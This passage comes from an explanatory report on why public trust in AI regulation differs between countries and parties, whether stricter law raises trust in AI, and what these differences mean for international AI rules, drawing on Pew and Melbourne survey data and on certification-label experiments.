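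Doubts about the state's competence do not explain the pattern within Brazil and South Africa well either. People there preferred company rules only for AI in the workplace. If they thought their state incompetent, they should also have wanted someone else to write the rules for police surveillance, where mistakes can put innocent people in prison. A simpler explanation is that they see the workplace as the companies' business.

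The experiment did not measure state capacity or how competent people thought their government was. Pew's question about trust in a country to regulate AI "effectively" comes closer. Only 36 percent of Brazilians trust their country to do so, and Brazilians prefer company rules, which fits the theory. But South Africans also prefer company rules, and 64 percent of them trust their country to regulate AI effectively. The theory could still be true, but two countries with small leads for company rules, one of them possibly due to chance, are not enough to test it.

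### Who is in power

Americans' trust in their country to regulate AI depends heavily on their party. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country, with 54 percent trusting it to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33 percent of Republicans.

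Different levels of worry about AI cannot explain this, because in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

A change of president allows a better test. If people trust the government more when their own party runs it, Republicans should have been more doubtful than Democrats under Joe Biden. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to a question that Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 and had last asked in 2024, while Biden was president. The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence, by party.

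| Little or no confidence in | Year and president | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024, Biden | 70 | 54 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026, Trump | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024, Biden | 60 | 59 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026, Trump | 53 | 65 |

The two parties changed places, as doubt about the government fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. These changes would fit a loss of confidence of about 5 points in both groups, plus an effect of about 15 points in either direction, depending on whether a person's own party was in power.

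Policy changed along with the president, so Democrats may have been judging what the government did rather than who ran it. They want stricter rules, and the Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws. This explanation fits Republicans less well, because most of them also want more regulation, yet they became more confident in a government that was offering less of it. Party loyalty is the likelier reason for their increased confidence.

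The parties also moved apart in their views of companies, so partisanship seems to affect more than trust in the current government. Voters may associate the companies with the president, since several technology executives have been close to the Trump administration.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Poushter and colleagues report that in most of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, supporters of the governing party trusted their country more than other people did. In a handful of these countries, people who did not support the governing party were also less likely to answer, so some of the gap there may come from people who had no opinion rather than from distrust.

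Partisanship explains much less about how countries rank. Even with their own president in office, Republicans were no more likely to trust the United States to regulate AI (54 percent) than people in the survey's median country were to trust theirs (55 percent). The 89 percent of Indians who trust their country to regulate AI must include many opposition voters, because Narendra Modi's alliance won less than half of the vote in 2024. Greece's governing party won about 41 percent of the vote in 2023, almost twice the share of Greeks who now trust their country to regulate AI.

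### What people think of AI

In the seven-country experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, with other characteristics held constant, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity, and the 23 percent who correctly answered three factual questions about AI scored 0.26 points higher than everyone else.

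Age, education and income mattered about as much as perceived risk. People over 64 scored 0.60 higher than those under 35, and the best educated scored 0.66 higher than the least educated. Part of the effect of knowledge and education may come from how carefully people answered the survey, because careless answers tend to pull a group's average towards the middle of the scale.

Support for regulation did not differ clearly between left-wing and right-wing people, or between people with high and low trust in their government. But people who trusted their government were more likely to choose it over companies to write the rules. Trust therefore seems to affect whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want any.

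Occupation also had no clear link with support for regulation, and Ehret found that people's reactions to job losses did not depend on the skills their work required. These results are surprising if people want AI rules mainly to protect their own jobs.

The link between seeing AI as a risk and supporting regulation does not hold when whole countries are compared. Respondents in China were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and they also had the highest average support for regulation. People who expect to benefit from AI may want rules that make it safe to use.

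The next table shows how much attitudes in each country still differ from those in the United Kingdom after adjusting for age, education, income, trust, knowledge, perceived risk and the other characteristics.

| Country | Average support for regulation (1 to 7) | Difference from the UK | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | – | – |
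| United States | 5.40 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| Germany | 5.30 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | −0.47 | −0.24 |
| India | 4.77 | −0.77 | −0.57 |

The controls explain about half of South Africa's difference from Britain and a quarter of India's. But they make the American and German differences larger, and move China from just above Britain to below it. All the characteristics and countries together account for only 15 percent of the variation in how much people want AI regulation.

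Attitudes to AI also correlate with trust in regulators. In 19 of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey, people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted their country to regulate it more than others did, according to Poushter and colleagues. In Greece the gap was 35 points. Either attitude could cause the other, because people who believe the state has AI under control have less reason to be concerned.

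### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The strongest evidence is about why attitudes differ between people in the same country. Party politics has the most support as an explanation, because attitudes reversed when the supposed cause did. Expected benefit is the best explanation so far for differences between countries, although nobody has shown that it causes them.

| Rank | Explanation | What it explains best | Main weakness |
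|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party in power | Which voters trust the government to regulate AI, and why this changes | The reversal comes from one country, where policy changed too |
| 2 | Personal perceptions | Who wants regulation, and who puts safety first | Cause and effect are unclear, and China does not fit |
| 3 | Income and expected benefit | Why people in emerging economies trust AI more | Rich exceptions, and new jobs did not count for more in poorer countries |
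| 4 | Culture | Perhaps why some Europeans worry more about responsibility and complaints | Tiny effect from ten country scores |
| 5 | State capacity | Perhaps why Brazilians prefer company rules at work | The experiment did not measure it, and India does not fit |

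## Does stricter regulation make people trust AI and its regulators more?

Many policy documents on AI are based on the assumption that law makes people trust the technology and that trust makes them use it. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission wanted an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI, and the preamble of the GDPR makes a similar case for the digital economy. Castro and Chivot (2019) call this the conventional wisdom among EU policymakers and consider it wrong. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that often criticises regulation, published a summary of their argument.

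Stricter regulation could plausibly make people trust AI and its regulators more. People take medicine without reading the clinical trials because they assume an authority has checked it. But regulation will build the same trust in AI only if people hear about the rules, believe somebody enforces them and feel safer as a result.

### The best evidence for the claim

The strongest support comes from the 47-country Melbourne study. Gillespie and colleagues measured perceived adequacy, the belief that existing laws and safeguards are enough, and found that it correlated with trust in AI systems at 0.67 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which is high for an opinion survey. Perceived adequacy also correlated with accepting AI (0.64) and using it (0.45).

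People who think the laws are adequate may also know more about AI or expect more from it, so the researchers compared several possible influences at once in a structural equation model. This method combines the answers to related questions into a single score for each attitude and corrects for some of the error in the individual answers. The researchers then specify which attitudes might influence which others, and estimate how strong each influence would have to be to reproduce the correlations in the data.

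| Possible influence on trust in AI | Strength of the arrow |
|---|---|
| Institutions: adequate safeguards, and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 |

The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Suppose two people know equally much about AI, expect the same benefits and worry about the same risks, but one scores a standard deviation higher on institutions. The model predicts that that person's trust in AI will be 0.62 standard deviations higher. The arrow from trust to acceptance of AI is 0.43, so the effect of institutions on acceptance through trust is about 0.27 (0.62 × 0.43). A direct arrow from institutions to acceptance adds 0.17. On this reading, both halves of the policy claim are correct.

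But the 0.62 combines beliefs about safeguards with confidence in universities, hospitals, companies and governments, so it doesn't measure the effect of law. Someone may have great confidence in hospitals without having thought about AI law. The model also uses only what citizens believe and has no data on the laws themselves, such as whether a country has a strict AI act or none.

The questions about adequacy and trust also overlap. One of the four adequacy statements was "There are enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. People who are comfortable with AI will tend to agree with it, and being comfortable with AI is very close to trusting it. Some people also agree with most statements they read, which would raise the correlation further.

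The main difficulty is that researchers choose the direction of the arrows themselves. A structural equation model can show that a diagram fits the data badly, but reversing an arrow may give a diagram that fits equally well. With only two attitudes, the fit is always the same, because a correlation of 0.67 gives an arrow of 0.67 in either direction. Gillespie and colleagues write in an appendix that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from their data, because they surveyed each person only once and relied on self-reports.

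Trust in AI could also lead people to believe that regulation is working. For example, a pollster might ask a man who has used a chatbot for a year without any trouble whether current law helps make AI safe. He doesn't know what the law is, but AI seems safe enough to him, so he supposes the law must be working and agrees.

### Judging laws that people have never heard of

This kind of guess must be common, because 83 percent of the people in the Melbourne study knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43 percent considered the laws and safeguards adequate. Even if everyone who knew of any rules thought them adequate, about 26 percent of all respondents must have judged them adequate without knowing of any. In the Czech Republic, only 5 percent knew of any rules, but 36 percent judged them adequate.

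Awareness of AI laws was highest in China, at 49 percent, and also fairly high in India, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. It was 24 percent in Singapore, Switzerland, Estonia and Latvia, and below 17 percent in the other advanced economies. These figures are self-reported, and nobody checked whether people who said they knew of a law could describe it.

Of people who placed themselves in a high income group, 69 percent thought AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28 percent of those in a low income group. AI laws are unlikely to explain much of this gap, because rich and poor people in the same country live under the same laws. Differences between countries in how many people call themselves rich may account for part of it. High earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI, and only 54 percent of them thought it needed regulation.

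*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) shows why ignorance of the rules matters even if the rules are good. It models users, AI developers and regulators with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies. Because regulation costs money, regulators in the model become lazy unless they are rewarded for good work, and developers then have little reason to build safe systems. One solution is for users to trust AI only if the regulator is effective. Careless regulation then drives users away, which gives both regulators and developers a reason to improve, as long as regulation is not too expensive.

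Such users would need to know how well their regulator works, but the Melbourne results suggest that few people do. Most people could not reward a good regulator or withdraw their trust from a bad one, because they would not notice the difference.

### Greece and Germany under the same law

The text of a law does not seem to produce trust on its own, since countries with the same law can have very different levels of it. Germany and Greece are both subject to the EU's AI Act, but Poushter and colleagues found that 70 percent of Germans and 22 percent of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

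The next table adds figures from the Melbourne study. Percentages are shares of adults, and a dash means Pew did not survey the country.

| Country | AI law at the time of the surveys | Safeguards adequate | Trust their country to regulate AI | Average trust in AI systems (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | AI Act, mostly not yet applied | 23 | – | 3.2 |
| United States | No general federal law | 29 | 44 | 3.8 |
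| Germany | AI Act, mostly not yet applied | 33 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Greece | AI Act, mostly not yet applied | 35 | 22 | 4.1 |
| Latvia | AI Act, mostly not yet applied | 52 | – | 4.3 |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | 52 | – | 4.3 |
| India | No general AI law | 73 | 89 | 5.2 |

Greeks and Germans give almost the same answer about safeguards, although they differ greatly in how much they trust their own country to regulate AI. Greeks even trust AI systems more than Germans do. People can evidently trust the technology without trusting the state to control it, and vice versa.

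Perceived adequacy also differs by 29 points between Finland and Latvia, two EU members with the same AI Act. Latvians answered exactly like people in Singapore, which relies mainly on voluntary rules. India had no general AI law at the time of the survey but had the highest perceived adequacy of all 47 countries, and most Indians said there was too much AI regulation. In this table, perceived adequacy follows people's trust in AI much more closely than it follows the law.

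This comparison is weaker evidence against the policy claim than it looks, because most of the AI Act did not yet apply when the surveys took place. The Melbourne team finished its interviews in mid-January 2025, before the Act's first duties began on 2 February. Pew surveyed people between January and June, when little more than the Act's bans was in effect.

Gillespie and colleagues compared countries under the AI Act with other advanced economies and found no difference in how adequate people thought AI rules were or in how aware they were of them. They, too, think the timing is the likely reason. But by then the EU had spent more than three years publicly debating, adopting and advertising the Act. If merely announcing a strict law reassured people, the comparison should have shown some effect.

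The team surveyed 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024, and the EU adopted the Act in between, so the results allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In Germany, the share of people who considered the rules adequate fell from 41 to 31 percent. Average ratings of adequacy on the seven-point scale fell by about a tenth of a point across the five EU countries compared, and by about the same in the eight other advanced economies. ChatGPT had come out and worry about AI had grown between the surveys, so Germans may have been judging the law against a bigger problem than before.

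South Korea had the largest rise, from 3.4 to 4.0. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in late December 2024, when the interviews were well under way, so the law can hardly have caused much of the rise.

### When distrust creates regulation

Law and trust may also be connected because distrustful people demand more law. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) uses a mathematical model to explain why people with bad governments often want more government. A small town can illustrate the model.

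Suppose 100 people live in the town and each could open a workshop. A workshop earns its owner between 0 and 100 euros a day, and 50 on average. Honest owners get rid of their waste properly, while dishonest owners dump it in the river. Each dishonest owner does 150 euros of damage a day, which the whole town shares.

The town can vote to require licences. The officials who issue them come from the same 100 people, so they are as likely to be dishonest as anyone else. Officials cannot tell which applicants will pollute, so the honest ones refuse everyone. Dishonest officials sell licences for bribes of 50 euros a day, the price that brings in the most money. Only the more profitable half of the dishonest owners buy one at that price. Honest owners refuse to pay bribes and stay closed.

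| Dishonest residents | Average result per resident without licences | Average result per resident with licences | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +50 euros | 0 | No licences |
| 20% | +20 euros | −1.50 euros | No licences |
| 60% | −40 euros | −13.50 euros | Licences |
| 100% | −100 euros | −37.50 euros | Licences |

As the last row shows, the average resident without licences earns 50 euros and suffers 150 euros of damage, a loss of 100. With licences, only half the workshops open. These earn 75 euros on average but each causes 150 euros of damage, so the average loss per resident is half of 75 euros, or 37.50. The bribes do not change the total because they only move money between residents. The town still has a net loss under corrupt regulation, but a smaller one than it would have with no regulation.

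If *d* is the share of dishonest residents, the average result is 50 − 150*d* without licences and −37.5*d*² with them. *d* is squared because a workshop opens under the licence system only if a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official. The two results are equal when about 37 percent of the town is dishonest. Above that share, people vote for licences.

Parents also decide whether to raise their children to be honest, based on the town around them. In a town with licences where everyone else is dishonest, a dishonest person makes an average of 12.50 euros a day from a workshop after paying the bribe, and another 25 euros from taking bribes as an official. An honest person makes nothing and suffers the same pollution, so parents who want their children to do well will raise them to be dishonest. In a town without licences there are no bribes to collect, and Aghion and colleagues assume that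 honest people are slightly more productive, so honest children do better.

The town can therefore settle into two stable states, or equilibria. In one, everybody is honest and nobody wants licences. In the other, everybody is dishonest and everybody wants licences, even though they know the officials are corrupt. People in the dishonest town would even prefer stricter rules, because closing every workshop would raise the result from −37.50 euros to zero.

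Renata, the retired school secretary who distrusts her government but wants a strict AI law, may reason a little like these residents. Her view makes sense if she expects unregulated companies to behave even worse than the government.

### How well the theory fits

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on as many as 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who say one can't be too careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Distrust explained about a third of the differences between countries in the number of steps. It explained only about a tenth of the differences in how strictly countries regulate employment, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with strict employment rules.

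People who distrusted others also wanted more state control than more trusting people in the same country, but usually not by much. They scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale of how much responsibility the government should take. In formerly communist countries, they were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy.

The reverse effect, from regulation to trust, is harder to test. The study tested it using the end of communism, when the state suddenly gave up much of its control over business in societies with little trust. Its model predicts that trust should then fall further, because the freedom to trade also gives people more freedom to cheat. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 points more in formerly communist countries than in other OECD members. Distrust of companies and of other people also rose more, but those differences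 could be due to chance.

So much else changed in eastern Europe in the 1990s that it is hard to attribute the fall in trust to deregulation alone. The link between distrust and regulation also disappears among poor countries. The evidence is therefore decent for the theory's explanation of why distrustful people want rules, but weaker for its explanation of how rules affect trust.

Finns are among the most trusting people in the world, but 86 percent of them say AI needs regulation, the highest share in the Melbourne study. Finland is the clearest counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that people in distrustful countries want the most AI regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, trust in government also made no clear difference to support for regulation.

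The theory fits the evidence better if it is about distrust of AI itself. Finns have the lowest trust in AI systems of all 47 countries. They may trust their neighbours and ministries but still distrust a chatbot built in California. Indians have almost the highest trust in AI, and only 48 percent of them think it needs regulation, the lowest share of any of the countries. Residents of the town likewise vote for licences more because of what they expect from workshop owners than because of their opinion of the officials.

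This would also help to explain the correlation of 0.67 even if laws had no effect on trust. People who distrust AI see more danger in it, want more rules and are less satisfied with the existing ones than people who trust it.

### Experiments with labels and seals

Experiments can establish the direction of cause because researchers randomly choose who learns about a safeguard. Most of these experiments have tested certification labels, which show that an AI system has passed an inspection. Such a label might be the part of a law that consumers see, although it is not itself a law.

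People expect labels and laws to increase their trust in AI. In the Melbourne study, 84 percent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its use, and 74 percent said they would be if an independent third party checked it. But these answers are predictions about their own feelings, which people often get wrong.

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate how much they would trust AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person chose one low-stakes case, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes case, such as a medical diagnosis. Average trust was 67 for low-stakes cases and 49 for high-stakes ones. The participants then learned about a real Swiss label that covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. When they rated the same AI again as if it had earned the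 label, average trust rose for both kinds of case.

Everyone in this survey saw the label, so there was no control group. Participants rated the same thing before and after reading about the label, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The interviews that accompanied the survey suggest that the label's content was not entirely clear. Only 2 of 12 people thought that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, and one dismissed the criteria as beautiful words.

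*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) used a better design, with three experiments in which some participants saw an AI system with a label and others saw it without one. The label raised trust in the system and the intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind it raised them further. The effect came mainly from people judging the system more competent and reliable, rather than from feeling warmer towards it.

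The first of these experiments had only 128 participants. The researchers chose this number so that they would probably detect a medium-sized effect, but they could easily have missed a small one. They recruited participants through social media and direct messages. The participants' average age was 28, two thirds lived in Germany, and nearly all had a university degree. People like these may understand a label better than the general public would.

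De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. Laws like the AI Act require formal checks only for high-risk systems. If those systems carry a visible mark, people may start to distrust a harmless spelling checker because it has none. Certification could then raise trust in some products and lower it in others, with little overall increase.

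Not all experiments found an effect. In *In seal we trust?* (2024), Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which kept them from picking the best-looking result afterwards. The seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

Another possible reason for the mixed results, described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels may work best for systems that people trust moderately. A seal adds little to a route planner that people already trust, and it won't persuade people who think a lie detector is nonsense.

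The exact wording used to describe AI may not matter much. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) compares two descriptions of the AI in cars. One question was whether such systems refrain from abusing the information and advantage they have over their users. The odds of a more favourable answer were about 20 percent higher with "trustworthy" than with "reliable", but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 13 percent to a rise of 67 percent, so there may have been no effect. Both groups read a positive word, so the experiment cannot show how either word compares with using neither.

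People's behaviour may also differ from the trust they report. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examines programs that invest money for their users and come with a mathematical proof that they follow certain rules. According to its subtitle, such proof is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust" but possibly decisive for how people invest. If that is right, surveys of trust could miss regulation's effect on behaviour, which matters most to governments hoping for more use of AI. The paper also reviews older research on seals for online shops, where the evidence is also mixed. One study found that a seal increased trust, while another found no effect, perhaps because its participants did not know what the seal meant.

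The trust a label creates may not survive a bad experience. The website OwnYourAI summarises an experiment in which certified and uncertified AI systems performed unreliably. People were more disappointed in the certified systems, and lost more trust in them, because the certificate had raised their expectations. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, but the same effect is familiar from other products.

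Together, the experiments support a modest version of the policy claim, namely that proof of an inspection can make people trust an AI system more, at least for a while, if they trust the inspector. A certificate from a national authority would therefore probably reassure few people in Greece, although one from the EU or a university might reassure more.

### What the GDPR did for trust

The GDPR is a useful precedent for the AI Act because it is also a strict and widely publicized EU law on digital technology, and it has applied since May 2018. Castro and Chivot point out that a year later, Europeans' trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade, and conclude that the GDPR had no impact on consumer trust.

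A comparison of Europe before and after the GDPR cannot rule out that trust would have fallen even further without the law. The GDPR began to apply two months after the news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, which may itself have reduced trust.

For *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?*, Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same people in Germany around the date the GDPR began to apply, and also ran an experiment. According to the data description, *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing*, one group received excerpts from the GDPR and the other received excerpts from the EU's rules on air passengers' rights. Both groups read about an EU law that protects consumers, but only the GDPR concerned data. The researchers then asked how much participants trusted companies such as Google and Facebook to protect their personal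 data.

Neither the survey nor the experiment supported the idea that the GDPR increased trust. This is the best evidence so far on a real digital law, and it goes against the policy claim. But it comes from one country and a short period, before regulators had imposed any of the large GDPR fines that later made the news. The few paragraphs of legal text used in the experiment may also have been a poor way to reassure people, and could even have reminded some readers of dangers they had not been thinking about.

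### The direction of cause, and how to find out

There is better evidence that people's attitudes shape their view of AI law than that the law shapes their attitudes. Most people don't know of any AI laws, but they still have opinions about whether the laws are adequate, and those opinions vary with their trust in AI and their income. Trust differs widely between countries with the same law, and neither the adoption of the AI Act nor the arrival of the GDPR had a measurable effect on it. The common claim that stricter law produces more trust is therefore unproven, and it is probably wrong about the last few years.

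Stricter regulation could still increase trust over time. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, and researchers have mostly tested how people react to texts and seals, rather than to years of enforcement. Southland, the imaginary country with one short rule and a powerful consumer agency, might slowly earn its citizens' trust through court cases they read about and products that rarely harm them. None of the experiments could detect such a gradual effect.

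More trust is not always better, either. *Bridging the Communication Gap* stresses that trust should match how trustworthy a system really is. For example, a law that forces companies to disclose that their hiring software makes many mistakes will succeed by making applicants trust the software less.

The EU's timetable allows a much better test. The duties for hiring software begin in December 2027, eight months before those for AI in medical devices, so during those months only hiring software will be under the new rules. Researchers could survey the same people about both kinds of AI in the autumn of 2027 and again in the summer of 2028, in several EU countries and in Britain and Switzerland.

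Suppose that trust in hiring software rises from 40 to 46 percent in the EU over these months, while trust in medical AI rises from 50 to 52 percent. The difference between the two increases, four points, would be a first estimate of the law's effect. If trust in hiring software rose just as much in Britain, that estimate would be wrong. Comparing Germany and Greece would show whether the effect depends on trust in the national regulator. Because hiring programs already on sale may stay exempt, the researchers would also have to record which applicants had dealt with a program that met the new rules.

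Within each country, a randomly chosen half of the participants should learn what the new duties are, while the other half reads about air passengers, as in the German experiment. If trust rises only among those who learned about the duties, people need to hear about the law before it raises their trust. If trust rises equally in both halves, the law may be working through better products, which people can notice without hearing of the AI Act. A simple comparison would need about 4,300 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 43 percent. That is several times as many as the Melbourne team questioned in any one country.

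A much cheaper experiment could test the opposite direction today, whether people's experience with AI changes their view of its regulation. Researchers would give some people a chatbot that answers well and others one that makes obvious mistakes, then ask everyone whether their country's AI laws are adequate. Since the laws would be the same for both groups, if people with the good chatbot rated them more highly, the difference would have to come from their experience with the AI.

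## What do these differences mean for international rules on AI?

The company behind the pharmacy's health chatbot can sell it in dozens of countries, each with its own law. International rules would spare the company some of the repeated work of complying with each law, and could keep it from moving to the country with the weakest regulator. Governments will find it easier to agree on such rules if their citizens want them and can accept the countries leading the drafting.

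### How much people want international rules

In the Melbourne study, where people could support several kinds of regulation at once, international law was the most popular. Support ranged from 60 to 86 percent across the 47 countries.

When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between proposals, international ones led national ones by only about 3 points, a much smaller lead than safety had over innovation. Many people like the idea of international rules, but few seem to care strongly about it.

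Support for international rules is also missing in China and the United States, where it would matter most. People in China preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where public opinion reflects a country's competitive position. People in a country that leads in AI may think international rules would hold back their own companies. This explanation is plausible, but China and the United States differ from the other five countries in many other ways, such as military power.

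An American president could probably sign an international agreement on AI without angering most voters, since having no preference is not the same as being opposed. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43 percent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it mattered little or not at all.

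Within countries, Lundgren and Tallberg found a stronger preference for international AI rules among people who want countries to solve problems together, even if that means giving up some national sovereignty. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that people who support international cooperation, and people who think AI benefits society, trust a wider range of actors to govern it, including their country's rivals. Li suggests that governments could narrow the trust gaps by stressing shared benefits. But these findings are correlations, so stressing shared benefits may not increase trust.

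### Whose lead people would accept

The EU, the United States and China are the obvious candidates to draft international rules on AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports how many people in 25 countries trusted each of them in 2025 to regulate AI effectively.

| | Median trust (%) | Median distrust (%) | Americans who trust it (%) | Where trust is high | Where trust is low |
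|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 | 34 | 43 | Germany, Netherlands, Nigeria, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya, Canada | Mexico, Argentina, Brazil |
| United States | 37 | 48 | 44 | Nigeria, Israel, India, Kenya | Most of Europe |
| China | 27 | 60 | 13 | Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Indonesia | Japan (7 percent), United States, most of Europe |

The EU's lead comes partly from countries outside it, where a median of 48 percent still trusted it. Americans trusted the EU about as much as they trusted their own country. Even so, none of the three is widely trusted everywhere. An EU draft would start with little goodwill in Latin America, and a US draft would start with little in Europe.

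Some people trust outside authorities more than their own state. About 40 percent of Greeks trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 22 percent who trusted Greece, and Nigerians trusted the United States much more than their own country. These people may find a rule from abroad more reassuring than one from their own parliament.

Most of these answers probably reflect people's views of the countries rather than of their AI laws. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent of people on the left. In Germany, 43 percent of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 percent of other Germans. A trade war or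 an election could therefore change these figures within months, even if AI laws stayed the same.

Pew asked about the three powers again in the 2026 survey that Lippert and three colleagues presented in September. This time China came first, with a median of 43 percent across seven middle-income countries trusting it to regulate AI, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the EU, according to The News International. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

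The increase from 27 to 43 percent in a year may not mean that trust in China rose, because none of those five places was in the 2025 survey. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the result comes from 12 countries and regions. Pew's whole survey grew from 25 countries to 37, also a difference of 12, so Pew probably asked this question only in places it had not covered the year before. If so, no country answered it in both years, and the two surveys cannot show a trend. China was already doing well in several middle-income countries in 2025, so a different list of countries might explain the whole increase.

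There is better evidence that China's general image has improved. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) reports that China leads in most of the countries Pew surveyed. Asia Times cautions that nearly half of the sample is middle-income countries, where China's lead is widest. The United States still leads in only six countries, but four of them (India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea) are near China. In the Philippines, 81 percent call the United States a reliable partner and 42 percent say the same of China. In Pakistan, 84 percent trust China and 36 percent trust the United States.

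People may like a country, or admire its technology, without wanting to follow it. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) describes another survey, in which trust in both countries' leadership fell. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of those countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. But people said they trusted their own country's AI models most, followed by Japan's and then America's. Opinions of Chinese models were divided.

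### Treaties and mutual recognition

A treaty is the most direct way to create an international rule. Governments agree on a text, their parliaments approve it, and each country writes it into its own law. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so it needs support from both parties.

Governments also have to believe that the others will comply. Suppose two countries consider a treaty that requires outside tests before a company may release a powerful model. Each country gains 3 points if both comply and 1 point if neither does. If only one complies, it gets nothing because its companies fall behind, and the other gets 2 points. A government that thinks the other will comply with probability *p* can expect 3*p* points from complying and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from cheating. Complying is better only if *p* is above one half. Two governments that want the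 tests will therefore not require them if each thinks the other will probably cheat.

If being the only one to cheat were worth 4 points, perhaps because the first company to launch takes most of the market, cheating would bring 1 + 3*p*. That is always more than the 3*p* from complying, so no amount of trust would be enough, and the treaty would need inspections and penalties.

Only 13 percent of Americans trust China to regulate AI effectively. That is a bad sign for an AI treaty that includes China, but not a decisive one, because a person can think China regulates AI badly and still expect it to keep a promise that is in its interest. However, a senator who votes for the treaty will have to explain that difference to voters.

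Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept each other's checks. Since 2019, for example, the EU and the United States have relied on each other's factory inspections for most human medicines, so a factory in Ohio doesn't need a second inspection by European regulators. The EU's AI Act similarly lets testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU certify high-risk AI systems for the European market. This would cover few products for now, because most providers of high-risk systems check their own systems.

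Mutual recognition is difficult when countries check different things or check them at different times. Norland, the imaginary country that licenses health chatbots, has nobody in its licensing office who can read code, so Southland would be unwise to accept its licences. Norland could not accept Southland's checks either, because Southland makes none before a product goes on sale. The EU has this same problem with the United States, where no federal office certifies hiring software.

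An arrangement that relies on foreign inspectors can last only if the public trusts them, even if most people never think about them. When the EU and the United States were negotiating a trade agreement in the 2010s, chlorine-washed American chicken became a symbol for Germans who distrusted American food rules. Complaints by a single distrustful citizen, the Austrian activist Max Schrems, led the EU's highest court to strike down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

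### Standards and the Brussels effect

Technical standards attract less attention. In 2023, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks and correct problems, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it. Governments can also refer to such standards in their laws. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on international standards, unless these are unsuitable for the members' aims.

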